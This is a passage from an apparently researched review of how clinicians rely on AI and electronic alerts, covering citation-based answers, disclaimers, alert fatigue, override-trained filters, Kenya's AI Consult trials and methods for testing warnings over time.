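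Later evidence on heatmaps is no more encouraging. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which heatmaps made radiologists quicker to defer to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. Such explanations save time when the advice is right but add to the harm when it is wrong. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

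The case for explanations rests mostly on experiments outside medicine. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) review several in *Show me the evidence*. In some, explanations helped people use AI more efficiently, and explanations that pointed out inconsistencies in a model's output helped them reason about it more critically. In others, people followed advice that was demonstrably wrong.

In their own experiment, 208 online workers decided whether to accept an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. Some saw reasons for the verdict, some saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and some saw only its percentage certainty. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict. Participants rated these documents as the most useful information whether the advice was right or wrong. They found explanations especially helpful when the advice was correct or the system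 was highly confident. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. If clinicians behave similarly, those who most need to check the system's advice would tend to read its explanations rather than the source documents.

An explanation seems most likely to help when it is easier to check than the advice. A patch of color on the right lung shows where the model found its evidence, but the doctor still has to decide whether there is pneumonia there. If the explanation instead says that the patient's white cell count is 18, the doctor can compare that with the laboratory result in seconds, and a result of 8 would be a good reason to doubt the diagnosis. The review of medical education reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. But even an explanation that is easy to check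 can be completely accurate and still support the wrong conclusion.

### Source citations

Citations are supposed to make an answer easier to check by linking it to a source. Chanda and colleagues built a system called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, passes the best excerpts to a language model, and displays the model's answer with the excerpts it used. They tested it with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total.

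For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. The physician judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then keep or change the original choice. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues then measured two kinds of reliance separately. Relative AI reliance is the share of decisions in which physicians switched to CORA's answer, out of those in which they were wrong at first and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which physicians kept their own answer, out of those in which they were right at first and CORA was wrong. A physician who always knew which answer to trust would score 100% on both, while one who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. The physicians scored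 64.3% on relative AI reliance and 64.6% on relative self-reliance.

The results changed greatly with the physicians' opinion of the citations.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

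Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have support. A source can cover the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. For example, a system might recommend a drug for a pregnant patient and cite a guideline that calls it the standard treatment but does not mention pregnancy. A doctor who finds the disease and the drug in the cited text may feel that the answer has been checked.

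Citations did not necessarily cause the drop from 92% to 34.8%. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, and physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have been more willing to see support for it. Misleading sources may also be easiest to find for questions with plausible wrong answers. The two percentages are based on only 48 decisions, and the confidence interval for the lower one runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show whether the citations did more good or harm overall.

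Physicians would lose useful evidence if they ignored CORA's citations. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question found at least one supportive source, compared with 65.8% otherwise.

The 92% has to be weighed against the correct advice that physicians rejected. Those who found no supportive source kept 23 right answers but turned down 33 correct ones from CORA. Across all 219 decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first, physicians ended with the right answer in 141. Following CORA every time would have given the right answer in 171. That gap reflects the questions more than clinical practice, since they were examination-style questions on which CORA did well, but it shows why resistance to wrong advice is a poor goal by itself.

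In everyday use, clinicians may not read the sources. In CORA's test, physicians had to judge every source before continuing, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. Warren and colleagues describe a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the system listed sources, although they opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen the sources for their quality, so the links could have helped people who judged them only by name. But Chanda and colleagues cite a result in which citations raised people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random.

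Chanda and colleagues suggest that software could state whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. Like other reliability warnings, this label would have misses and false alarms.

### General disclaimers

The simplest warning is a fixed sentence under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes. Because it is the same for right and wrong answers, it doesn't help a clinician tell them apart. At best, it can correct a clinician's general tendency to trust the system too much.

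CORA's results give a rough idea of the harm general distrust could do. In decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right at first, physicians made 110 changes that corrected an error and 17 that abandoned a right answer. If a disclaimer had persuaded them to drop one change in ten, whether or not the change was right, they would have lost 11 corrections and avoided about 2 errors. The balance would be better with a less accurate system, and general distrust could have helped if CORA had been wrong more often than right in these disagreements.

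There is little direct evidence on disclaimers for clinicians. The closest is from Qazi's second trial, which used a notice of ChatGPT's test accuracy. This was more informative than a standard disclaimer because it included a number, but doctors saw it together with the traffic light, so its separate effect is unknown. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that disclaimers work, since its doctors were still susceptible to errors even after a course on evaluating a language model's answers. Clinicians may also stop reading a message that never changes, but testing this would require a study longer than one session.

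Wording that varies with the answer is more promising. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance. Such a phrase works as a reliability warning if the system uses it only for doubtful answers, but it would lose its meaning if a developer added it to every answer to be safe.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, requires clinicians to record a diagnosis before the software displays its own. This is meant to stop them from looking only for features that fit the software's answer.

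Reading the case before seeing the model's predictions is not enough to prevent overreliance. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians saw the history, test results and X-ray first, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by 12 points. However, they did not have to record a diagnosis before seeing the predictions, and doctors who have done so may be less willing to abandon it.

Physicians using CORA had to write down their own answer before seeing its advice. They still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong, and about two-thirds when a source seemed to support the wrong answer. Writing down an answer first therefore does not make doctors immune to bad advice. The study cannot show whether it makes them more resistant, because every physician answered first. Some of the improvement in accuracy may also have come from looking at the question a second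 time.

A likely drawback of having doctors answer before they see advice is that they will defend their mistakes as well as their correct answers. CORA's physicians kept a wrong answer, or replaced it with another wrong one, in 61 of the 171 decisions in which CORA was right. Some may have been attached to their first choice, and others may have had sensible doubts about the sources. A trial could separate the benefit from the drawback by randomly assigning doctors to answer before or after they see the same advice, then comparing how often each group follows it when it is right and when it is wrong.

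Cognitive forcing also takes time, and a doctor who has to enter a diagnosis for every routine case may start to type whatever the software will accept. A hospital could limit the requirement to decisions in which an error would be serious, or to a random sample of cases. Even a sample would give the hospital a record of what clinicians thought before they saw the advice, which it needs to calculate the two reliance measures for its own staff. A log of final decisions is not enough, because the entry is the same whether a doctor agreed with the software from the start or gave up a correct diagnosis to follow it.

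## Can alerts be made fewer and fitted to the patient and the clinician?

Labels, explanations and required first answers all give the clinician more to read or do. A hospital can also remove alerts, starting with rules that rarely change an order. Some hospitals have many such rules. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a Sydney teaching hospital that in 2015 switched on every type of medication alert its software offered. Four years later, the hospital asked its doctors to help redesign the alerts.

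To choose which rules to drop, staff can count how often each one fires and how often it leads to a justified change. Suppose one rule fires 600 times a month and another fires five times, and each prevents two errors. The first takes 300 alerts to prevent an error and the second takes two or three, so the first is the better one to drop, unless the errors it prevents are deadly. Hospitals find it hard to drop rules. Van der Sijs and colleagues concluded in 2008 that there were few opportunities to turn off frequently overridden drug alerts safely. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, mention safety concerns and pressure from patient-safety groups as obstacles. Removing a rule can also be riskier for staff than adding one, because they may be blamed for the one patient it would have helped, and nobody gets blamed for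 adding another rule to a crowded screen.

### Ranking alerts and sending them to someone else

A hospital can keep a rule but make its alerts less prominent. In a typical severity ranking, the most dangerous problems trigger an interruptive alert, moderate ones appear at the edge of the screen, and minor ones go into a list or are not shown.

The strongest evidence for showing only severe alerts comes from a trial that Bakker and colleagues published in 2024. They limited drug interaction alerts in nine Dutch intensive care units to combinations considered high-risk for intensive care patients, introducing the change to the units in random order. Staff then gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations per drug administered. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports that the change also shortened stays in intensive care. But four of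 the units had not used interaction alerts before, so the change added alerts there, and the trial doesn't isolate the benefit of having fewer.

Hussain and colleagues compared 42 alert designs from studies published between 2007 and 2017 and found no sign that prescribers accepted ranked pop-ups more often than others. But an average over all tiers could hide an improvement. Suppose doctors accept 15% of alerts before a hospital ranks them. Afterwards, they accept 80% of the severe alerts, which make up a tenth of the total, and 10% of the rest. The overall rate rises only to 17%, even though doctors now accept most of the severe ones.

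Passive alerts, which clinicians can ignore without closing them, have had good results in a few studies. In the review of 69 studies, all four that used only passive alerts found that prescribing improved. None of the four was a randomized trial, and 38 of the 43 non-randomized studies of interruptive alerts also found an improvement. Most of the non-randomized studies in the review did not account for seasonal changes. A passive alert is probably best for problems that can wait, since a busy doctor may not see it.

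Hussain and colleagues found better results when alerts went to pharmacists, who then contacted the prescriber if necessary. They counted an alert as accepted if the prescription changed, even if the doctor closed the alert and changed the order later. By this measure, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice in interruptive pop-ups and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. Only seven studies used these other methods, and four of those involved pharmacists.

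The researchers suggest that pharmacists are more polite than a pop-up, that prescribers are used to consulting them about drugs, and that they filter out irrelevant alerts. The filtering alone could explain much of the difference. If a pharmacist receives 100 alerts and passes on 30, and the prescriber acts on 20 of those, the prescriber has accepted 67% of the pharmacist's advice but only 20% of the original alerts. The pharmacists' alerts also tended to concern antibiotics or doses for patients with poor kidney function, and prescribers may especially welcome pharmacists' advice on these. A fairer test would randomly send the same alerts to prescribers or pharmacists and count the dangerous orders that remained.

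Pharmacists can also receive too many irrelevant alerts, as those at the children's hospital did. Rerouting would therefore work best if the hospital first removed the alerts nobody needs, then sent pharmacists the ones that call for their knowledge.

### Alerts that block the order

A hard stop, at the other extreme, is an alert that prevents the clinician from going ahead or makes doing so difficult. Definitions vary. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, found hard stops in 19 of 80 trials of active alerts, but they counted any alert that the user had to respond to before continuing.

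Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a much stricter kind of alert in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*. It was meant to stop doctors from combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the nearly hard-stop alert or to usual practice. Clinicians who received the alert gave up the order for at least ten minutes 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the other group.

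Although the trial was a great success by the usual measure of alert acceptance, the researchers stopped it early because four patients had their treatment delayed, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. The review of 69 studies classifies these delays as not having led to a harmful outcome. Even so, a patient with a serious infection may need this antibiotic despite the interaction, and a doctor can often manage the bleeding risk with a lower warfarin dose and more blood tests.

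The trial also shows why a high acceptance rate is weaker evidence for a hard stop than for an ordinary alert. A doctor who meets a hard stop may change the order because there is no quick alternative, not because the alert was persuasive. Hussain and colleagues left hard stops out of their comparison for this reason. The case for a hard stop is strongest when almost no patient could need the order, as with the order for 38.5 antibiotic tablets.

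Even an accurate alert that leaves the doctor free to choose may not improve patients' health. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which software can detect from a rise in creatinine. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021), F. Perry Wilson of Yale University and colleagues randomly assigned 6,030 patients with the condition at six hospitals to have an alert shown to their clinicians or to receive usual care. Within two weeks, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. An earlier single-hospital trial led by Wilson also found no benefit.

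The alerts may even have harmed patients in two non-teaching hospitals, where 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those in usual care. These hospitals contributed only about an eighth of the patients, so the difference could be partly or wholly due to chance. A safer conclusion is that telling clinicians about a condition isn't enough when they already know about it or have no treatment that reliably reverses it. If an alert told them that a particular drug was damaging the kidneys, they could at least stop that drug.

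### Using what the record shows about the patient

Many alerts are irrelevant only for certain patients. ACE inhibitors, a common group of blood pressure drugs, and potassium supplements can each raise potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* describes software that checks the patient's last potassium result when a doctor orders both, and makes the alert stronger or weaker accordingly.

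If a patient's potassium was low yesterday, the supplement is probably meant to treat it, and the alert could stay at the edge of the screen. If the potassium was already high, the alert should interrupt the clinician. If the last result is eight months old, the software should treat it as missing and recommend a new test, to avoid BEACON's problem with old lactate results.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* offers some indirect support for using laboratory data to tailor alerts. Alerts that linked a drug to a laboratory test improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, including two of three randomized trials, whereas drug interaction alerts did so in 5 of 10. These counts don't measure the size of the improvements, and the two groups of alerts addressed different problems, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a hospital added laboratory results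 to its existing interaction alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that tailoring alerts to patient data was one of the most common remedies for alert fatigue, along with tailoring by severity or clinical relevance, but that doesn't show that it works.

A record can also show that a patient has already tolerated a drug. If someone with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken penicillin without a reaction, an allergy alert at the next order has little value. The same could apply to interaction alerts for two drugs that a patient has taken together for years. Once clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study had overridden a drug alert, they almost always overrode its repeats, so silencing these alerts would probably cause few complaints.

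But an earlier prescription is not enough evidence that a patient tolerates a drug, because the patient may never have taken it. Tolerance can also end. Two drugs that were safe together for a patient at 60 may become dangerous at 75, when the kidneys clear them more slowly. A sensible rule would bring back the alert after a change in dose, a new drug that affects the same organ or a marked fall in kidney function. It would also keep the allergy record visible, so that clinicians could correct errors in it instead of relying on the software to hide the alerts those errors cause.

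### Filters trained on past overrides

Writing such exceptions for thousands of rules is slow. Developers can instead train a filter on past alerts, with details of the drug, the patient and the clinician, to predict which alerts clinicians will override. The filter then hides new alerts whose predicted chance of an override exceeds a set limit. *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* (2022) describes a test on more than three million alerts from University of Utah Health. The filter could have removed about half of them while keeping 99% of those that users had not ignored. Because the test used old records, it could not show whether clinicians would respond better to the remaining alerts.

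The effect on safety depends on that. Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 alerts a month, of which 100 correctly call for a change to the order. Clinicians act on 40 of those 100. A filter then hides 500 alerts, including 10 of the correct ones.

| | No filter | Filter, same attention | Filter, better attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Correct alerts shown | 100 | 90 | 90 |
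| Positive predictive value | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| Share of correct alerts acted on | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Errors prevented | 40 | 36 | 54 |

If clinicians act on the same share of correct alerts as before, the filter saves them time but lets through four more errors a month. To break even, they would have to act on 40 of the 90 correct alerts that remain, or 44%. In general, the break-even response rate is the old rate divided by the share of correct alerts that the filter keeps. If this filter kept only 70 of the 100, clinicians would have to act on 57% of them. These figures also treat all errors as equally serious. If one of the ten hidden alerts would have prevented a death, a gain of 14 minor corrections might not make up for it.

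Evidence is mixed on whether fewer alerts make clinicians more attentive, so a hospital shouldn't assume it will get the result in the last column. It can test this by giving the filter to a random half of its clinicians and comparing how many correct alerts each half acts on.

A more serious problem is that a filter trained on overrides can make clinicians' existing mistakes permanent. Suppose that the clinicians in the example accept no incorrect alerts, and that a filter predicts their behavior perfectly. It would show the 40 alerts they would have accepted and hide the other 960, including 60 of the 100 correct ones. Clinicians would save a great deal of time, and developers could report that the filter had kept every accepted alert, but clinicians would no longer have the chance to act on those 60.

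Real logs contain many such mistakes. Reviewers judged most of the interaction overrides in Nanji and colleagues' study inappropriate, so a filter trained on them would mostly learn to hide alerts that deserved a response. Logs can also miss clinicians' responses to alerts. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which prescribers accepted 18% of alerts when researchers counted only clicks in the alert window, but 47% when they included later changes in the patient's chart. A filter trained on the clicks would treat many useful alerts as useless. Counting later changes can overstate the alerts' effect, though, because doctors might have made some of those changes anyway. The reasons doctors select for overriding alerts can also be unreliable. Another study found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases where the doctor had promised it.

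Once a filter trained on clinicians' overrides hides a type of alert, clinicians no longer respond to that alert, so there is no new data on whether it is useful. If a new drug or a change in patients makes the alert important again, the filter has no data that would show this. Developers could help by training the filter on reviewers' judgments instead of overrides, and by still showing a small random sample of the alerts it would hide. Both take effort, and reviewers may apply different criteria, but without them the filter can only reproduce what clinicians already do.

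### Adjusting alerts to the clinician

Alerts can be tailored to the clinician who reads them. A kidney specialist may not need a reminder that a drug requires a lower dose in kidney failure, while a surgical resident might. The junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues suggested personalized alerts as a remedy for fatigue. Hussain and colleagues' review included systems that let users set their own threshold and one type that let only a specialist override the most serious alerts.

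Few studies have tested these ideas. Of the 106 randomized trials of decision support in Chen and colleagues' review, only seven analyzed results by type of user, and only 14 of the trials that used alerts measured alert fatigue or asked users about it. Jabbour and colleagues found that withholding predictions had different effects on clinicians with and without experience of decision support. This finding justifies larger trials but is too uncertain to use in setting an individual clinician's threshold. Job titles are also only a rough guide to what clinicians know. A kidney specialist may know less than a resident about an epilepsy drug, and a doctor covering another ward at night is still listed under their usual specialty.

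Personal thresholds create a further risk when several people handle the same order. Suppose the software hides an interaction alert from a senior doctor because senior doctors usually override it, but shows it to the pharmacist. The pharmacist may assume that the doctor saw the alert and had a reason to dismiss it, and may approve the order even though nobody has considered the interaction. In the phenytoin case, two pharmacies and a resident failed to stop the wrong dose even without this source of confusion. The software should therefore show staff who handle the order later whether the prescriber saw the alert.

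Hiding alerts also makes it less clear who is responsible for a missed danger. A doctor cannot respond to a hidden alert, and the committee set the threshold without seeing the patient. If the filter was learned from data, nobody may have decided to hide that particular alert. A hospital can reduce the uncertainty by naming someone to approve each filter and recording every alert the filter hides.

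### Timing help to a clinician's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether software should respond to how much the user trusts it, which changes from one case to the next. They recruited medical doctors and laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The laypeople answered school science questions. The doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from lists of symptoms, choosing among four conditions.

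Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw a simulated AI system's answer and stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. The doctors were right 74% of the time without advice. They used only the version of the system whose stated confidence was well calibrated, and it was right 71% of the time.

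Doctors' trust in the system was strongly related to whether they accepted its diagnoses. When they disagreed with the system, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the system show some participants reasons for its answer only when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong only when their trust was above 8. Each experiment had 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each group. Across the settings, the supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the contrary reasons reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Final decisions were more accurate when the same person could receive either kind than when they could receive only one. Doctors who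 saw supporting reasons for every answer made less accurate decisions than those who saw none.

Some of the benefit may have come from the delay, because the software made people wait 15 seconds before answering when it displayed supporting reasons. In a separate experiment with laypeople, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no added text, reduced overreliance when trust was high. Displaying an AI "thinking" message before the advice did not help.

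The largest obstacle is finding out how much a clinician trusts the software. In the experiment, participants reported their trust after every problem, which would add another interruption in a clinic. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from earlier answers and outcomes, but none detected low or high trust with an F1 score above 0.5. The participants also learned immediately whether the advice was right, whereas a doctor may not find out for weeks, or ever.

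High trust can also be justified. If software is right 99% of the time, a doctor who rates their trust in it at 9 out of 10 may be judging it correctly, and a list of reasons to doubt it would mostly put them off good advice. The researchers suggest adjusting for the difference between the doctor's trust and the software's accuracy on that kind of case. They also recommend telling users that the system is modeling their trust. Otherwise, a doctor would not know that the system was choosing its arguments to suit their state of mind.

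### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult combines several of the simpler ideas and has been tested far more in real clinics than trust-based warnings have. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and see patients on their own. An earlier version gave feedback only when asked, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the later version, which runs throughout every visit.

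Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can leave the decision unchanged whatever the color. The design also resembles cognitive forcing, because clinicians enter their own decision before they see the model's comment.

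Small details affected the number of alerts. Early versions issued too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the standard. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a new review of half-finished notes and produce another red alert. The developers added the green mark later, after noticing that clinicians without it waited to see whether a warning was coming.

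Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of the records. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

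The alerts did not achieve this alone. In the first month, clinicians had the tool and initial training, but the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues to coach users, and told each clinician how often they finished a visit with a red alert unresolved and how they ranked against peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Ranking clinicians this way can encourage them to take good alerts seriously, but it could also push them to obey bad ones or to word their notes so that the red alert disappears.

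The color for treatment gave some indication of whether the treatment contained an error. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with red for treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. Red was usually right partly because treatment errors were so common, and green did not reliably mean that the treatment was free of errors. For the choice of tests, the color had no clear relation to errors.

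Even at the end of the study, 35% of visits with the tool produced a red result at the first review of at least one section, down from 45% at the start. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

The reviewers judged written records, and clinicians who had the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in documentation. Pairs of reviewers agreed only fairly well on what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

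A later randomized trial, published in June 2026, made patients' health its main outcome. According to ReachMD, it assigned 52 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. epocrates reports that, among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers who did not know which group each clinician was in again gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and the researchers linked no serious adverse event to the tool.

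The trial had so few treatment failures that it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. If the groups were about equal in size, a rough calculation gives a range from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more, and allowing for differences between clinicians would probably widen it. Fourteen days is also too short to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi says AI Consult helped her catch an infant's heart murmur that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. If the officer had sent the child home, the defect might not have caused a treatment failure within two weeks, so the trial's main outcome could have been the same either way.

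## How should a warning be tested, monitored and regulated?

The Kenyan trials compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, so they can't show how much the red pop-ups contributed. To find out whether a warning is worth displaying, a hospital has to vary the warning while keeping the advice the same. That takes a large trial, but the hospital can learn a lot beforehand without showing the warning to anyone.

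### Running the detector silently

A hospital can first run the detector on live patient data and record its flags without displaying them. This shows how the detector handles late laboratory results, empty fields and unfamiliar scanners, which the developers' test data may not include. The log also shows when each flag would have appeared. If most flags come after the doctor has signed the order, the hospital can fix the timing before anyone learns to ignore the warning.

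Staff should then count the flags per clinician per shift, because an average per patient may not show how many each clinician has to read. The detector in the 1,000-case example flags 13.5% of suggestions, so a doctor who sees 40 suggestions in a shift would get five or six warnings. A doctor in a clinic with a new scanner might get 20. The count should include the alerts clinicians already receive, since five more warnings matter less to someone who gets ten a day than to someone who gets 100. Only six of the 106 trials in Chen and colleagues' review mentioned other decision support in use at the site.

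The next step is to check whether the flags are right. Suppose the program makes 20,000 suggestions in a month and the detector flags 2,700. Reviewers who don't know which suggestions were flagged examine 200 flagged and 400 unflagged ones, and find 60 errors among the flagged and five among the unflagged. This implies about 810 errors in all the flagged suggestions and 216 in all the unflagged ones, so the detector catches about 79% of errors.

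That figure is uncertain because five errors in 400 unflagged cases are compatible with a true error rate from 0.4% to 2.9%. Even if the estimate for the flagged cases is right, the detector's sensitivity could be as low as 62% or as high as 92%. If the reviewers examined 1,600 unflagged cases and found 20 errors, the range for sensitivity would narrow to about 71% to 86%. Most of their extra effort should therefore go into unflagged cases, although they will find few errors there. If they examined only flagged cases, they would learn nothing about the errors the detector misses.

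If a detector produces too many flags or misses too many errors during a silent run, it can go back to its developers at no risk to patients. But a silent run can't show how clinicians would respond to the warning.

### Why short experiments can mislead

The cheapest way to study how clinicians respond to a warning is a vignette study, in which they make decisions about written cases instead of real patients. These studies help compare several wordings of a warning and discard the worst, but they tend to overestimate how well warnings work in practice.

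One reason is that these experiments usually include far more wrong advice than doctors would meet in practice. If half of all suggestions were wrong, 89% of the detector's flags in the 1,000-case example would be correct, instead of 30%. Participants would therefore learn to take the warning more seriously than hospital doctors, who would find that most flags are false alarms.

Participants in a vignette study have no other patients, so they can spend a minute investigating a warning without keeping anyone waiting. The study also ends before they have formed habits. Chen and colleagues cite a trial of a diabetes tool in which use declined within a year once the incentives to use it stopped. A warning that doesn't help in a vignette study is therefore unlikely to help on a busy ward, but one that does help still needs a longer test.

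Longer trials often don't account for habits either. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that help people make decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 accounted for the possibility that people's behavior changes as they use the algorithm.

### What a longer trial should estimate

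Wang and Baiocchi define four effects of giving people help from an algorithm. Their definitions also apply to a warning in a trial where every group sees the same advice and only the warning varies. The table shows invented results six months into such a trial.

| Doctors' experience of the warning | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had it | 80% |
| See it today for the first time | 86% |
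| Have had it throughout | 82% |
| Had it until yesterday | 78% |

The global effect compares doctors who have always had the warning with those who have never had it. In this example it is 2 percentage points, which is the benefit the hospital gets. The immediate effect compares doctors who see the warning for the first time with those who have never had it, and is 6 points. The habituation effect compares doctors who have always had the warning with those who are new to it, and is −4 points. The global effect is the sum of the other two. A one-day study would measure only the immediate effect, which here is three times the lasting benefit.

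The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the warning with those who never had it. It is −2 points here, so the doctors who had the warning have become slightly worse at finding errors unaided. This matters even if the hospital never removes the warning, because doctors who depend on it may miss errors in cases the detector doesn't flag.

Whether these effects are positive or negative can suggest a remedy. If a warning helps at first and then loses its benefit, the hospital might show it less often or retrain the staff. If it does harm at first but helps later, doctors need practice before they use it on patients. This doesn't explain doctors' behavior, though. A fading benefit could mean that doctors ignore the warning or that they trust anything that comes without a warning, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which.

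The choice of whom to randomize can also affect a trial's results. Researchers randomized patients in 24 of the 106 trials in Chen and colleagues' review, so the same doctor could see the software's advice for one patient and not for the next. Doctors in such a trial develop only part of the habit of following advice that they would develop if the software were always on. Suppose doctors who always see the advice eventually follow it 20 percentage points more often out of habit, and the advice is right 90% of the time. Doctors who see it for half of their patients might follow it only 10 points more often. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of a choice between two options, each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 points of accuracy, so a long trial that randomized patients would understate the advice's benefit by 8 points.

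Alert fatigue causes the opposite error, because doctors tire of the software more slowly when they see its mistakes half as often. With comparable numbers, the trial would overstate the benefit by 0.8 points. The error is small because only wrong advice causes fatigue in this model. Warnings that are usually false would tire doctors much more.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects with a stepped double wedge design, in which some people always have the assistance, some never have it, and others start or stop at staggered times. This avoids the bias but needs many participants. In their simulations with strong automation bias, the design needed about 175 participants to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomizing each decision did. With the strongest alert fatigue they simulated, it needed about 5,800. Few hospital trials could recruit that many clinicians,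 so a trial of a warning will probably need a simpler version with fewer starting and stopping dates.

### What to measure besides agreement

Most studies of reliance record whether the clinician accepted the software's answer. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that this measure can miss both the benefits and the failures of decision support. Clinicians often follow only part of a recommendation, and even a wrong diagnosis may prompt a test that helps the patient. Software can also help with tasks other than the decision, such as explaining a treatment to a patient or justifying it to a colleague.

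These objections apply especially to warnings, because a warning is meant to make someone check. Suppose a doctor sees a warning that a lactate result is 22 hours old and orders a new test, which confirms the original advice. A study that counts only changed decisions would record no effect, even though the doctor checked as intended. Researchers should therefore also record new tests, corrected data and calls to colleagues, along with the time these take.

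Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in realistic conditions. For example, radiologists in a study could write their reports in free text, as they do for real patients, instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. They also caution against applying results from one role of a tool to another. A warning that works in a second opinion on a scan may not work in a bedside alert.

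Their paper is a short position statement based largely on their own research, and it doesn't test whether broader measures lead to better software. Using more measures also makes researchers more likely to find a favorable result by chance. A trial can reduce this risk by naming its main outcomes in advance and using the other measures only to help explain them.

### A trial of one warning

Emergency doctors often have to treat a patient before a radiologist has reported on the X-ray. If a program suggests findings to them, the radiologist's later report can show whether the program was right, provided that the radiologist writes it without seeing the program's suggestion. A trial could randomly assign 40 emergency departments to four groups of ten. It would randomize departments rather than individual doctors because doctors who work together will tell each other which warnings to ignore.

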